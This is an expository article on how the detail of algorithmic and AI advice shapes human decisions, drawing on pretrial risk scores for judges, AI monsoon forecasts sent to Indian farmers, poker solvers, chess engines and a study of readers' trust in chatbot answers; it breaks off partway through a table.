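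A change in Kentucky helps separate the effect of advice from that of information, which the experiment with loan specialists couldn't do. Judges there already saw risk scores. From June 2011, according to the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous in *Algorithmic Help* (2023), they also received recommendations, but only for defendants below a set score. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that advice to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. The predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that the official tool supported. If so, a simple recommendation can influence a decision more than a more precise risk score would.

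### Why better scores might not mean better decisions

Judges do respond to the scores. Their decisions shifted in Dane County and Kentucky, and at the cut-offs in the mid-Atlantic city and in sentencing. Judges ignoring the scores therefore probably doesn't explain the small gains, though they may still underweight them, as the radiologists seemed to do with their AI model's probabilities.

Another possibility is that the categories are too coarse. Angelova and colleagues tested part of this by training a more sophisticated machine-learning model on the same facts as the city's points formula. It would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points, a sixth of the increase caused by the judges' overrides. Those facts therefore held little additional predictive information for a better formula to use. Even releasing everyone would have produced an estimated misconduct rate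 of 14.7%, compared with 13.8% if the court released only the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. These results don't show what judges would do with the full 0-to-30 total. Judges had the training and the data to calculate it themselves, but no study here randomly showed some judges the total and others the six-point score.

The remaining explanation is that judges act on other information or have other aims. In the mid-Atlantic city, the better and worse judges used the facts behind the score in much the same way. The worse judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, and consistent misuse of these facts accounted for only 0.7 of those points. The better judges lowered it by 1.5 points, apparently by making good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the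 worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

Some of the other information was irrelevant. When a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release the other defendants who came before them over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. A more precise score would not have prevented this reaction, since the crime had nothing to do with these defendants.

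Judges may also do worse because their aims differ from the algorithm's, which is harder to rule out. A judge who fears violence more than missed hearings could look unskilled on a measure that counts them equally. When Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with each offence weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But judges also have careers to protect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual decisions soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

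## Monsoon forecasts sent by text message to 38 million farmers

In May and June 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare texted forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. A county can adjust its risk table to suit the few judges who use it, but these farmers had far more varied needs. The forecasts came from AI weather models, and the researchers behind them argued for sending probabilities instead of a yes-or-no message.

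Much of Indian farming depends on one rainy season of about four months. Farmers who sow in the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, but those who wait too long lose part of the season. The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. That date is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes the forecasting method and argues for expressing forecasts as probabilities.

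### From daily rainfall to five probabilities

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues chose the weather models by testing six AI systems on past monsoons (*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, 2026). No system was best on every measure. The team chose Google's NeuralGCM and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS partly for practical reasons. One of the other systems needed about 100 times as much computing, and another sometimes predicted a summer with no monsoon at all. The monsoon arrives only once a year, and most of the systems had trained on weather up to about 2018, which left six seasons outside their training data. The team therefore also tested the open-source systems on the years 1965 to 1978.

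The researchers then reduced the models' output in stages.

| Stage | What it produces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weather models | Daily rainfall for the coming weeks, from 30 runs of NeuralGCM and one of AIFS | – |
| Averaging | One rainfall forecast per model for each cell of 2° by 2° | Differences between villages, and between the 30 runs |
| Summary | The wettest five days and driest ten days starting in each of the next four weeks | Rain on particular days |
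| Blend with past onset dates | Probabilities that the rains will start in week 1, 2, 3, 4 or later | The day they will start |

Much of the detail that the averaging removed had little value, because nobody can forecast a particular day's rain well three weeks ahead. The start of the season is more predictable because it is part of a shift from dry to wet across the continent. But a 2° cell is roughly 200 km on each side, and the rains can reach one end of it well before the other.

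The blend uses the historical dates because the weather models can't forecast far enough ahead. The team counted the rains as started only if no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days, since such a spell can kill seedlings. Forecasting a start 30 days ahead would therefore require 60 days of rainfall forecasts, and no current AI model has any skill that far ahead. The blend instead gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when the rains have usually lasted. It also corrects NeuralGCM's raw probabilities, which were overconfident.

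The team used weeks instead of days partly because it had so few past monsoons to learn from. The blend predicts each of four outcomes, with "later" as the remainder, from nine quantities for each of four weeks plus a constant, which makes (9 × 4 + 1) × 4 = 148 coefficients. The same formula with 28 separate days would need about 7,000. The main data set covered 32 cells over 25 years, so it contained at most 800 local onsets, and neighbouring cells often share the same weather. This was too little data to support a daily forecast from this formula.

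The ministry sent no forecasts to areas where onset dates vary widely within a cell, or where dry spells often follow the first rains. This avoided misleading farmers there, but it also excluded some of those who would benefit most from a reliable warning of a false start.

### One message for two farmers

Aitken and colleagues argue against coarsening forecasts because farmers' circumstances differ. One has irrigation or drought-tolerant seed, another has a relative with a salary, and a third will lose everything if the crop fails. The sender can't see these circumstances, so it can't know each farmer's decision threshold. In their example, a 30% chance of a false onset could be too risky for a farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop but acceptable to one with a secure outside income.

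Suppose the first rains have come, and two invented farmers, Meena and Arjun, must decide whether to plant now or wait. If the rains continue, planting now earns either of them 10,000 rupees more than waiting. If a dry spell kills the seedlings, Arjun loses 10,000 rupees in seed and labour, which his wife's salary can cover. Meena has borrowed to plant and would have to sell her bullocks, so a failed crop would cost her 40,000 rupees. At a 30% risk, planting now is worth

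Meena: 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 40,000 = −5,000 rupees

Arjun: 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 10,000 = +4,000 rupees.

Meena should wait and Arjun should plant. Her threshold is a 20% risk and his is 50%.

| Chance of a dry spell | Meena's average gain from planting now | Arjun's average gain from planting now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5,000 | +8,000 |
| 30% | −5,000 | +4,000 |
| 60% | −20,000 | −2,000 |

A yes-or-no message must group the 30% risk with either the 10% or the 60%. Suppose the three risks are equally common and both farmers know what the message covers. If "safe" means 10% or 30%, Meena's gains and losses from planting after a "safe" message cancel out, so the message is worth nothing to her. If "risky" means 30% or 60%, Arjun still does best by planting after a "risky" message, but he loses 2,000 rupees on average when the risk is 60%. Each version works for only one farmer, while the percentage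 lets both choose correctly.

The loan specialists, by contrast, all had the same threshold, so one cut-off could suit them all. A message with three levels, divided at 20% and 50%, would serve Meena and Arjun as well as the exact percentage, so their example doesn't show that farmers need every percentage point. Millions of farmers have many more thresholds among them, but rounding to the nearest 10 points would still do most of them little harm.

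Aitken and colleagues use Blackwell's theorem to prove their general result, so the result also assumes that people understand the probabilities they receive. They accept that understanding varies with wording and context, and that senders need to test their messages carefully.

### Beating what farmers already know

Farmers can also see for themselves whether the rains have started. Forecasters often ignore this when they measure how much a forecast adds. They compare the forecast with the historical distribution of onset dates, which stays the same however late the monsoon is.

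In a cell at about 18° north, the fixed baseline gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. In most years they have already started by then. A farmer looking at a dry field on 26 June knows that this isn't one of those years, and should calculate

chance of onset next week, given none so far = chance of onset next week ÷ chance of no onset so far.

Aitken and colleagues put the result at 42%. Together, the 9% and 42% figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years, since 0.09 ÷ 0.42 is about 0.21. They call a baseline that updates in this way an "evolving-expectations" model. Their rule is to send a forecast only if it beats that model.

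The choice of baseline can change whether a forecast looks better or worse. Suppose an AI model gives a 30% chance in this situation, and the rains do start in 42% of such weeks. By the formula used earlier for rounding, the model's average Brier score is 0.42 × 0.58 + (0.30 − 0.42)², or 0.258. The fixed baseline's forecast of 9% scores 0.353, so the model appears 27% better. But the farmer's own forecast of 42% scores 0.244, so replacing it with the model's 30% would leave the farmer less well informed.

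A farmer who combined the two sources correctly would not be harmed, but Aitken and colleagues expect some farmers to take a forecast at face value. They therefore included the evolving expectations in the blend, so that its probability already accounts for the late rains. Their proof covers farmers who adopt that probability or combine it correctly with what they know, but not farmers who raise a 42% forecast because the rains are late. Those farmers would be counting the same fact twice, as the radiologists seemed to do.

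The AI weather models on their own failed this test at lead times beyond a week, but the blend passed. From 2000 to 2024, the blend's Brier score for the coming week was about 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's, and it kept a smaller advantage out to four weeks. In the older test years, the advantage lasted only three weeks.

The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, but stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks. The blend's Brier score was about 20% better than the fixed baseline's. The researchers argue that this baseline is easier to beat than the evolving-expectations model, but the blend beat that model in 2025 too. The score leaves out seven cells where the programme failed because the rains had started, by the researchers' definition, before the first forecast went out.

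### Putting the odds into a text message

An earlier trial in Telangana, a state in southern India, used a much simpler message. About 40 days ahead, a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced a probability for each possible onset date. Global Issues' *India's Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024) reports that the researchers thought a range of likely dates would be easy for farmers to understand. The message, quoted by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, told farmers that the monsoon was "likely to start over Telangana between June 11th and June 19th" and that a dry spell would probably follow. In tests on the previous fifty years, the forecast had been right about 73% of the time.

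A nine-day range is less precise than a full set of probabilities, but it was more precise than what farmers knew. J-PAL reports that some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others did, and that fewer than 10% received weather information from the government or its farm advisers.

In 2024 the ministry texted onset forecasts to 850,000 farmers in Telangana. Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, helped design the service. PxD's *Scaling Insights* reports that farmers valued precise onset dates, information about how accurate past forecasts had been, and brevity. These are hard to combine, because a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, and adding the record of past accuracy makes the message longer.

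PxD has also tested probabilities more directly. For its *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making*, researchers in the state of Karnataka had farmers play games with invented forecasts in several formats to find out which format would suit a weekly phone service. In a game, unlike a real season, the researchers know the true odds, so they can check whether a player's choice fits those odds.

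For the 2025 programme, Aitken and colleagues used focus groups to help word the messages so that farmers would understand the probabilities. Farmers said they didn't regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the team changed the forecast to count onsets only after the monsoon had reached Kerala. The University of Chicago, where many of the researchers work, reports that farmers liked knowing how likely a forecast was to be right. PxD (2025) describes several rounds of message testing with farmers but doesn't include the final wording or any comprehension scores. The texts gave probabilistic forecasts and went out weekly in five languages.

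The team's public maps show how much information a short summary can lose. In *Forecast Issued* (2025), each cell shows the five probabilities as bars, and its colour marks the two consecutive weeks with the highest combined probability. The first week or "later" can be marked alone if its probability is above 65%. The colour therefore has six possible values and carries at most 2.6 bits.

Suppose the chances of the monsoon arriving in week 1, 2, 3 or 4, or not within four weeks, are 10%, 25%, 35%, 20% and 10% in one cell, and 5%, 28%, 32%, 5% and 30% in another. Both cells get the colour for weeks 2 and 3, which together have a 60% chance in each, but the chance of no monsoon within four weeks is three times as high in the second cell. A farmer who only wants to know when to hire a plough may lose nothing by seeing just the colour, while one deciding whether to buy drought-tolerant seed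 would want to know the chance of no monsoon within four weeks.

### Changed plans as a measure of value

Aitken and colleagues would judge a forecast by whether farmers changed their decisions, not by whether their harvests improved. One reason is that a single season has only one outcome. If a forecast correctly gives an 80% chance of a flood and no flood comes, farmers who took precautions earn less than neighbours who didn't, and including more farmers in the study wouldn't change that. Measuring the forecast's average value would require results from many seasons and regions.

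Another reason is that farmers may accept less income in exchange for safety. In the researchers' example, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. With insurance, the farmer gets 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. The farmer's satisfaction is the square root of income, so a drop from 20 to 0 hurts more than a drop from 100 to 80.

| | Average income | Average satisfaction |
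|---|---|---|
| Never insure | 90 | 9.0 |
| Always insure | 74.5 | 8.5 |
| Insure only when the forecast gives a 50% chance of drought | 89.7 | 9.3 |

In one year out of five, the forecast in the last row gives a 50% chance of drought, and in the other four it rules drought out. It makes the farmer better off by this measure, but a study of income would find a small loss.

Decisions are also easier to measure than harvests, which depend on pests, prices and luck. But a changed decision is good evidence of a forecast's value only if the forecast was well calibrated and the farmer understood it. A farmer who reads a 30% risk as a certainty will also change plans, and the radiologists changed their estimates without becoming more accurate. Studies that count changed plans therefore also need to test whether people understood the message.

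The Telangana trial provides fairly strong evidence that forecasts change farmers' plans, because researchers randomly chose which of 250 villages would receive one. According to PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected planted more land, tried new crops and invested more, while those who learned that it would be shorter planted less land. The right response to the same forecast depended on what each farmer had expected, so telling all of them to plant more, or all of them to plant less, would have misled some.

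The evidence from 2025 is weaker. PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing and land preparation because of the forecasts. These figures come from phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. According to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, the farm ministry's call centres phoned 7,275 farmers in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar, selected at random from the register of a government payment scheme for landholders.

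PxD's entry gives no response rate, and farmers who remembered or liked the text may have been more willing to talk. Those who answered were telling a government call centre about a government service, which may have encouraged favourable replies. The surveys also had no comparison group. Farmers adjust their sowing dates to the weather every year, and many would have done so without a text in a season when the monsoon stalled for weeks. The surveys covered only two states, so even accurate results could not show how many of the 38 million farmers in 13 states changed their plans.

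A randomised comparison in the state of Odisha avoids some of these problems. The state government made voice calls with the forecast in 57 randomly chosen blocks (subdivisions of a district), but not in about 60 others. Researchers surveyed 2,058 farmers across both groups. The trial's registration, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025), lists farmers' understanding of probabilities among the outcomes. Neither this registration nor PxD's entry reports any results. Farmers in both groups also received the texts, so the trial can measure the added effect of a voice call but not the effect of the forecast itself.

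The economist Michael Kremer, an author of the monsoon studies and a co-founder of PxD, estimated in 2025 that AI weather forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. By the argument in his paper, one season of harvests could not confirm or refute that estimate.

### Forecasts for 3,196 blocks in 2026

On 11 May 2026 the IMD launched its own AI-based system, which forecasts the monsoon's arrival separately for 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. The 2025 programme had sent forecasts for only 28 cells. The new system issues probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The IMD also launched a pilot in Uttar Pradesh that forecasts rainfall on a 1 km grid.

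Local forecasts could help farmers at the edge of a 200-km cell, whose rains may come long after the cell's average date. But most blocks in the new system have no station of their own in the long rainfall record that Masiwal and colleagues used to check onset forecasts. That record comes from a fixed network of 1,380 stations across India, fewer than half the number of blocks. The IMD also uses satellites and radar, which may fill some of the gaps. To show that the extra detail is real, the IMD would have to compare the block forecasts with both local rainfall and a coarser forecast for the surrounding area.

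The following season, the IMD forecast on 15 May that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, five days early, but it came late. In *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) describe how erratic rain in June then shortened the time for sowing, and they criticise local advice as weak. In July a minister told parliament that the IMD's AI-based monsoon and weather advisories had reached about 52.8 million farmers. The government had not specifically assessed what AI had done for farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

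## Poker and chess players using engine output

A poker opponent may notice how someone plays and change tactics, so good strategy depends partly on being hard to predict. Programs called solvers therefore recommend actions in exact proportions, such as betting a certain hand 67% of the time, but nobody can follow them that precisely at the table. Chess engines recommend a single best move, which anyone can play, but the player may not be able to find the moves that need to follow it.

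### What a poker solver computes

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards and uses up to five public ones. The dealer turns up three of these on the "flop", one on the "turn" and one on the "river". Players bet before the flop and after each of these stages. A player who faces a bet can match it (call), raise it, or give up the pot (fold). A bluff is a bet with a weak hand that can win only if the opponent folds.

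A solver starts from the hands each player might hold, the size of the pot and the permitted bets. It searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing alone. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes John Nash's 1950 proof that every finite competitive game has at least one such equilibrium. Solvers commonly play both sides many times, shifting both strategies after each round toward the actions that would have done better. The answer is each side's average strategy over all rounds.

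A poker solver's answer is usually a mixed strategy, which chooses between actions at random with fixed frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat someone who always throws rock by always throwing paper, and the only strategy that can't be exploited is to throw each at random a third of the time. Bluffing works the same way, because opponents can fold to any bet from a player who never bluffs and call bets from one who bluffs with every weak hand.

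At an equilibrium, a strategy mixes two actions only if both earn the same on average against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. If betting earned more than checking (passing without a bet), the strategy would always bet. So when a solver bets a hand 67% of the time, a player who always bets it loses nothing immediately. Mixing at the solver's frequency protects the player against an opponent who learns from their play.

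### What a wrong frequency costs

Suppose a player named Rosa reaches the last round of betting 100 times. The pot is 1 each time, and she can bet 1 or check. In 60 of these hands she has the winning cards, and in the other 40 she wins only if her opponent, Karl, folds. Karl can only call or fold.

Karl wins 2 by calling a bluff (the pot and Rosa's bet) and loses 1 by calling a strong hand. If *b* is the share of Rosa's bets that are bluffs, his average gain from calling is

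2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1.

Karl's average gain from calling is zero when *b* is one third, so he then does equally well by calling or folding. He should always fold if Rosa bluffs less, since he loses 0.25 per call on average when *b* is 25%, and always call if she bluffs more, since he gains 0.20 per call on average when *b* is 40%.

Rosa always bets her 60 strong hands, so she needs 30 bluffs to make *b* one third, 20 to make it 25%, and 40 to make it 40%. The table shows how many pots' worth of chips she wins over the 100 hands.

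| Bluffs as a share of Rosa's bets | Karl always folds | Karl calls half the time | Karl always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 25% | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| One third | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 40% | 100 | 90 | 80 |

Karl's equilibrium strategy is to call half the time. A bluff then wins one pot as often as it loses one, so Rosa earns 90 pots per 100 hands however often she bluffs. If she bluffs at 25% or 40%, she earns 10 fewer only if Karl notices and responds correctly. If he responds the wrong way, she earns 10 more.

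Karl would have to see Rosa's cards after more than 100 similar bets to tell with much confidence whether she bluffs 25% of the time or a third of the time. That would take a long time, because he sees her cards only when he calls. If she bluffed too little in every kind of situation, he would notice sooner, because he could combine the evidence from all of them.

Knowing Karl's habits can help Rosa more than knowing the exact frequency. If he calls everything, she should stop bluffing, which raises her winnings from 90 to 120. But if he realises and starts folding, her winnings fall to 60. The former professional Igor Kurganov told Scientific American that players who adjust to an opponent's mistake become exploitable themselves.

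### How professionals simplify

A real solver gives frequencies for a great many situations. Two private cards and a flop can combine in about 26 million ways before anyone bets on the flop, although many of these differ only in their suits. Even for a simpler form of two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, researchers needed 6 terabytes to store a near-perfect strategy, as Ganzfried and Yusuf note in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (2016). A player can memorize only a tiny part of such a strategy.

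People also randomise badly in their heads. Scientific American cites research on rock-paper-scissors showing that people are slightly more likely to repeat a throw that has just won. A player could use a watch instead, betting only when the second hand is in the first 40 seconds of the minute to get a frequency of 67%, but would still have to remember that frequency.

In *Why I’m More Exploitable Than You* (2026), the professional player Phil Galfond begs readers not to waste time memorising frequencies. He looks for thresholds instead, asking which hands are strong enough to bet at all. For example, on a flop of king, seven and five, a solver holding a king and a ten, which makes a pair of kings, might bet 70% of the time and otherwise check. With two queens, it might never bet. Galfond remembers only that a pair of kings is strong enough to bet here and a pair of queens isn't. A few lines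 later he gives the frequency for the king and ten as 75%, but his advice doesn't change.

This simplification keeps the more important part of the solver's answer. Betting a hand that the equilibrium strategy never bets can lose money immediately, even against an opponent who doesn't adapt. Betting a mixed hand too often costs money only if the opponent adapts, as in Rosa's case.

Memorising solver output accurately may not help much, even where it's possible. In *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)*, Galfond describes a solver that might bet 90% of the time after one turn card, but only 20% of the time, with a bet three times as large, after another card that looks almost the same to a person. The right betting frequency on the flop also depends on correct play on the turn and river. For example, a solver may bet a weak hand on the flop because certain later cards will make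 it a good bluff. A player who copies the flop bet but misses those bluffs may do worse than one who never bet.

Galfond accepts that his method makes him more exploitable in theory than most professionals he faces, but he changes his play often enough to be "a moving target". He says this way of studying has earned him a seven-figure sum. That shows a strong player can win with it, but nobody has compared it with memorising. Scientific American reports that professionals memorise solver advice for simple and common situations, and look for general lessons in rarer ones. Liv Boeree, a former professional, told the magazine that most players who refused to use solvers at all fell behind.

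### Rules taken from 100,000 solved games

Galfond worked out his thresholds by studying solver output. Ganzfried and Yusuf tried to have a computer find such rules. They used a small game in which two players each put 0.50 into the pot and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. The first player can bet any multiple of 0.1 up to 3, and the second can call or fold. A full strategy for the first player needs 310 probabilities, one for each combination of 31 bet sizes and ten cards.

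If every card is equally likely, one equilibrium strategy checks with cards 3 to 6 and bets 1.8 with the 10. With the 1, the worst card, it bets 0.1 with probability 0.091, 0.6 with probability 0.266 and 1.8 with probability 0.643. It bets the same sizes with strong cards, so an opponent can't identify a bluff from the size of the bet.

The researchers solved 100,000 versions of the game, varying the chances of receiving each card. They trained decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to predict the bets from those chances and the player's own card. A tree only four questions deep suggested two rules.

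- **80–20 rule:** with a hand that beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's possible hands, check or make a tiny bet.
- **All-in rule:** with a hand that beats 95% of them, bet everything, provided that at least 10% of the opponent's possible hands are strong.

Both rules are easy to remember, but they leave out part of the solution. When all cards are equally likely, a player with the 10 bets 3 under the all-in rule but 1.8 under the equilibrium strategy above. Neither rule covers how often to bluff with a very weak hand, which can matter more. In one version of the game, the first player always has either the best or the worst card, with equal probability, and the second has a middling one. In the solution, the first player bets 3 every time with the best card and 75% of the time with the worst. Bluffs then make up 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or three sevenths, of all bets. The calculation used for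 Karl gives the same share, since a caller wins 4 against a bluff and loses 3 otherwise. The first player earns an average of 0.875 per hand with this strategy, but only 0.5 if they never bluff and the opponent has learned to fold.

Ganzfried and Yusuf didn't measure how much a player would lose by following their rules, and didn't ask anyone to try them. They also considered having people memorise a few solved games and copy the most similar one. This method predicted the solutions well, but a player at the table would have to work out which game was most similar.

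### Why rounding improved some poker programs

Some poker programs played better after their designers removed rare actions from their strategies, even though a computer can store the exact frequencies and randomise perfectly. One method, thresholding, drops every action below a set frequency. With a 5% cutoff, a strategy that folds 3% of the time, calls 37% and raises 60% becomes one that calls 38% and raises 62%. Purification goes further and keeps only the most likely action, or a few of the most likely.

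Removing small frequencies from a computed strategy can improve it, because they may be only errors in the calculation. A program that averages over many rounds of practice keeps traces of its early mistakes. If it tried a bad action in 30 early rounds and then abandoned it, the action still has a frequency of 3% after 1,000 rounds. Designers also have to simplify a large game before they can solve it, which introduces further errors.

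Claudico, a program that played four leading professionals in 2015, used thresholding in this way. According to Ganzfried's *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015), its designers set higher cut-offs for later betting rounds, where the calculation had fewer samples and was less accurate. On the river, Claudico solved the situation again during play, more accurately, and the designers didn't round its actions. Ganzfried writes that similar adjustments had significantly improved earlier programs' performance.

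More recent evidence comes from Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares they can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that picks from at most its three most likely moves and randomises only when it calculates that this is safe. Over 1,000 games, it scored 70.2% against a version of itself without these limits. Obscuro has seconds per move and works from a few hundred sampled positions when up to a million or so may be possible, so its small probabilities are probably unreliable too. The limits on randomness didn't make it easy to exploit, at least for a person. The world's top-ranked player lost to it 16 games to 4, despite having a night to study the first ten.

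Claudico also rounded its opponents' bets, with worse results. Its designers couldn't solve a game with every possible bet size, so the program treated each bet as one of the nearest sizes on its list. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but it looked up a strategy for having put in about 7,000. It folded, although calling was worthwhile with about a 25% chance of winning and it had about 33% against its opponent's cards. In another hand, a professional's raise was slightly smaller than the smallest raise on the list. Claudico had about a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did so. It later folded a good hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

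These errors came from merging situations that called for different actions, whereas thresholding removed distinctions that were mostly noise. A commercial solver's answers are also approximate, so people who study with one may not need to learn a raise that it recommends 2% of the time, though the difference between a small bet and a large one is often worth learning.

### "Play this move" or "this position matters"

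Chess players see the whole board, so they don't need to randomise to hide anything. Engines such as Stockfish play far better than any human and rank the available moves with very precise scores. A player can use only the top move, but even that may be more detail than is helpful.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, play full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it only told them that the moment was critical, which the researchers call an attention signal. In the rest, players had no help. Identifying one move among about 30 legal ones takes nearly 5 bits of information, while an attention signal carries at most one bit.

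According to the researchers' INSEAD Knowledge article, *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, action and attention signals both led to better results than no help. The action signal improved the immediate move more, but players who received it made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. After an attention signal, players did better on both the critical move and later ones. For expert players, the attention signal provided more than 70% of the action signal's benefit, though weaker players gained less from it. The article doesn't give the sizes of the other effects, so readers can't tell how much of the action signal's initial gain was lost to later mistakes.

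An alert that a strong move exists is useful to experts because they can often find the move once they know it is there. A novice may search just as hard and not find it, so the alert's usefulness depends on what the user already knows.

The loan specialists discussed earlier also did well with a signal that was close to a recommendation, but their decisions were independent of one another, whereas each chess move affects the next decision. Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and a disrupted train of thought. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The engine's move may also have started a plan the player didn't understand. The article doesn't separate these explanations, but a different experiment provides evidence for the last one.

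### Moves a weaker player can follow up

An engine ranks moves on the assumption that perfect play will follow. Suppose one move wins by force, but only if the player then finds five precise moves in a row, and any slip loses. A player who finds each one 80% of the time will win about 33% of these games (0.8⁵). If a quieter move would give that player a 60% chance of winning, it is the better recommendation. For an expert who finds each move 98% of the time, the forcing move wins about 90% of games and is probably the right choice.

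In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes this calculation. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would move and how their games would end. Their method, Valuemax, recommends the move that gives a player of that rating the highest expected score.

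The researchers first compared Valuemax with Stockfish in simulations, using 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. With one recommendation per game, Valuemax's advantage was more than 2% for near-beginners rated 800, but only about 0.3% for very strong players rated 2400.

Valuemax's advantage over Stockfish depended on how often the engine chose the player's moves. For simulated players rated 800, Valuemax was better when it chose up to half of the moves. For those rated 2400, it was better only up to about one move in twenty. Beyond that, Stockfish did better, because an engine that chooses many of the moves can play the follow-up moves that its earlier ones depend on.

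The team then recruited 20 people from chess clubs, who played 600 games in total. Directly testing the small differences found in the simulations could have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers chose positions where their model predicted that Valuemax's move would do at least 20% better than both Stockfish's move and a typical player's. Each game started just after a Valuemax move, a Stockfish move or a typical human move, and the participant played on from there.

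Participants rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's moves than after either alternative, and the gap was more than 35% at the lowest level. At the highest level, participants did equally well after Valuemax's and Stockfish's moves, although the model had predicted the same advantage of at least 20% for Valuemax there. Strong players apparently handled Stockfish's positions better than the model predicted.

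The weaker players did worse with Stockfish's moves because the resulting positions were harder for them to play. Laziness after receiving advice can't explain it, since these participants saw no signal. Hard positions may also have caused some of the mistakes after action signals in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment, particularly among weaker players.

The large gains apply only to positions chosen to produce them, and the benefit would be much smaller in a typical position. The opponent in every game was the researchers' own model of human play, which Valuemax had used to choose its moves, so Valuemax may do less well against real people, who make different mistakes. Because the recommended move had already been played, the experiment can't show whether players would have accepted it.

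An engine can also give a player more than an alert but less than a full move. In hand-and-brain chess, one partner chooses a piece and the other decides where to move it, so when an engine chooses the piece, the person still decides where it goes. In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Kevin Yang, a US national master, used this format to study how people decide when to trust an AI partner and when to take control.

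## How the length and exactness of a chatbot's answer affect readers

A chatbot usually answers in prose without showing the probabilities behind its answer, so readers have to judge from the wording whether to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that readers of ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well.

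### Two gaps between model and reader

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, scaled them to add up to 100%, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

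Each model also wrote explanations of its answers. The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, and each judged 40 answers. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The model's default explanations were shown to 122 participants. The other 179 saw explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers varied these openings independently of the model's confidence.

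The researchers then compared the readers' ratings with the models' confidence in two ways. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. The calibration gap is the readers' error minus the model's.

Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, so random ratings would score 50%. The discrimination gap is the model's score minus the readers'.

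The researchers estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for 65–75%, and "sure" for anything higher.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
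| Readers, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
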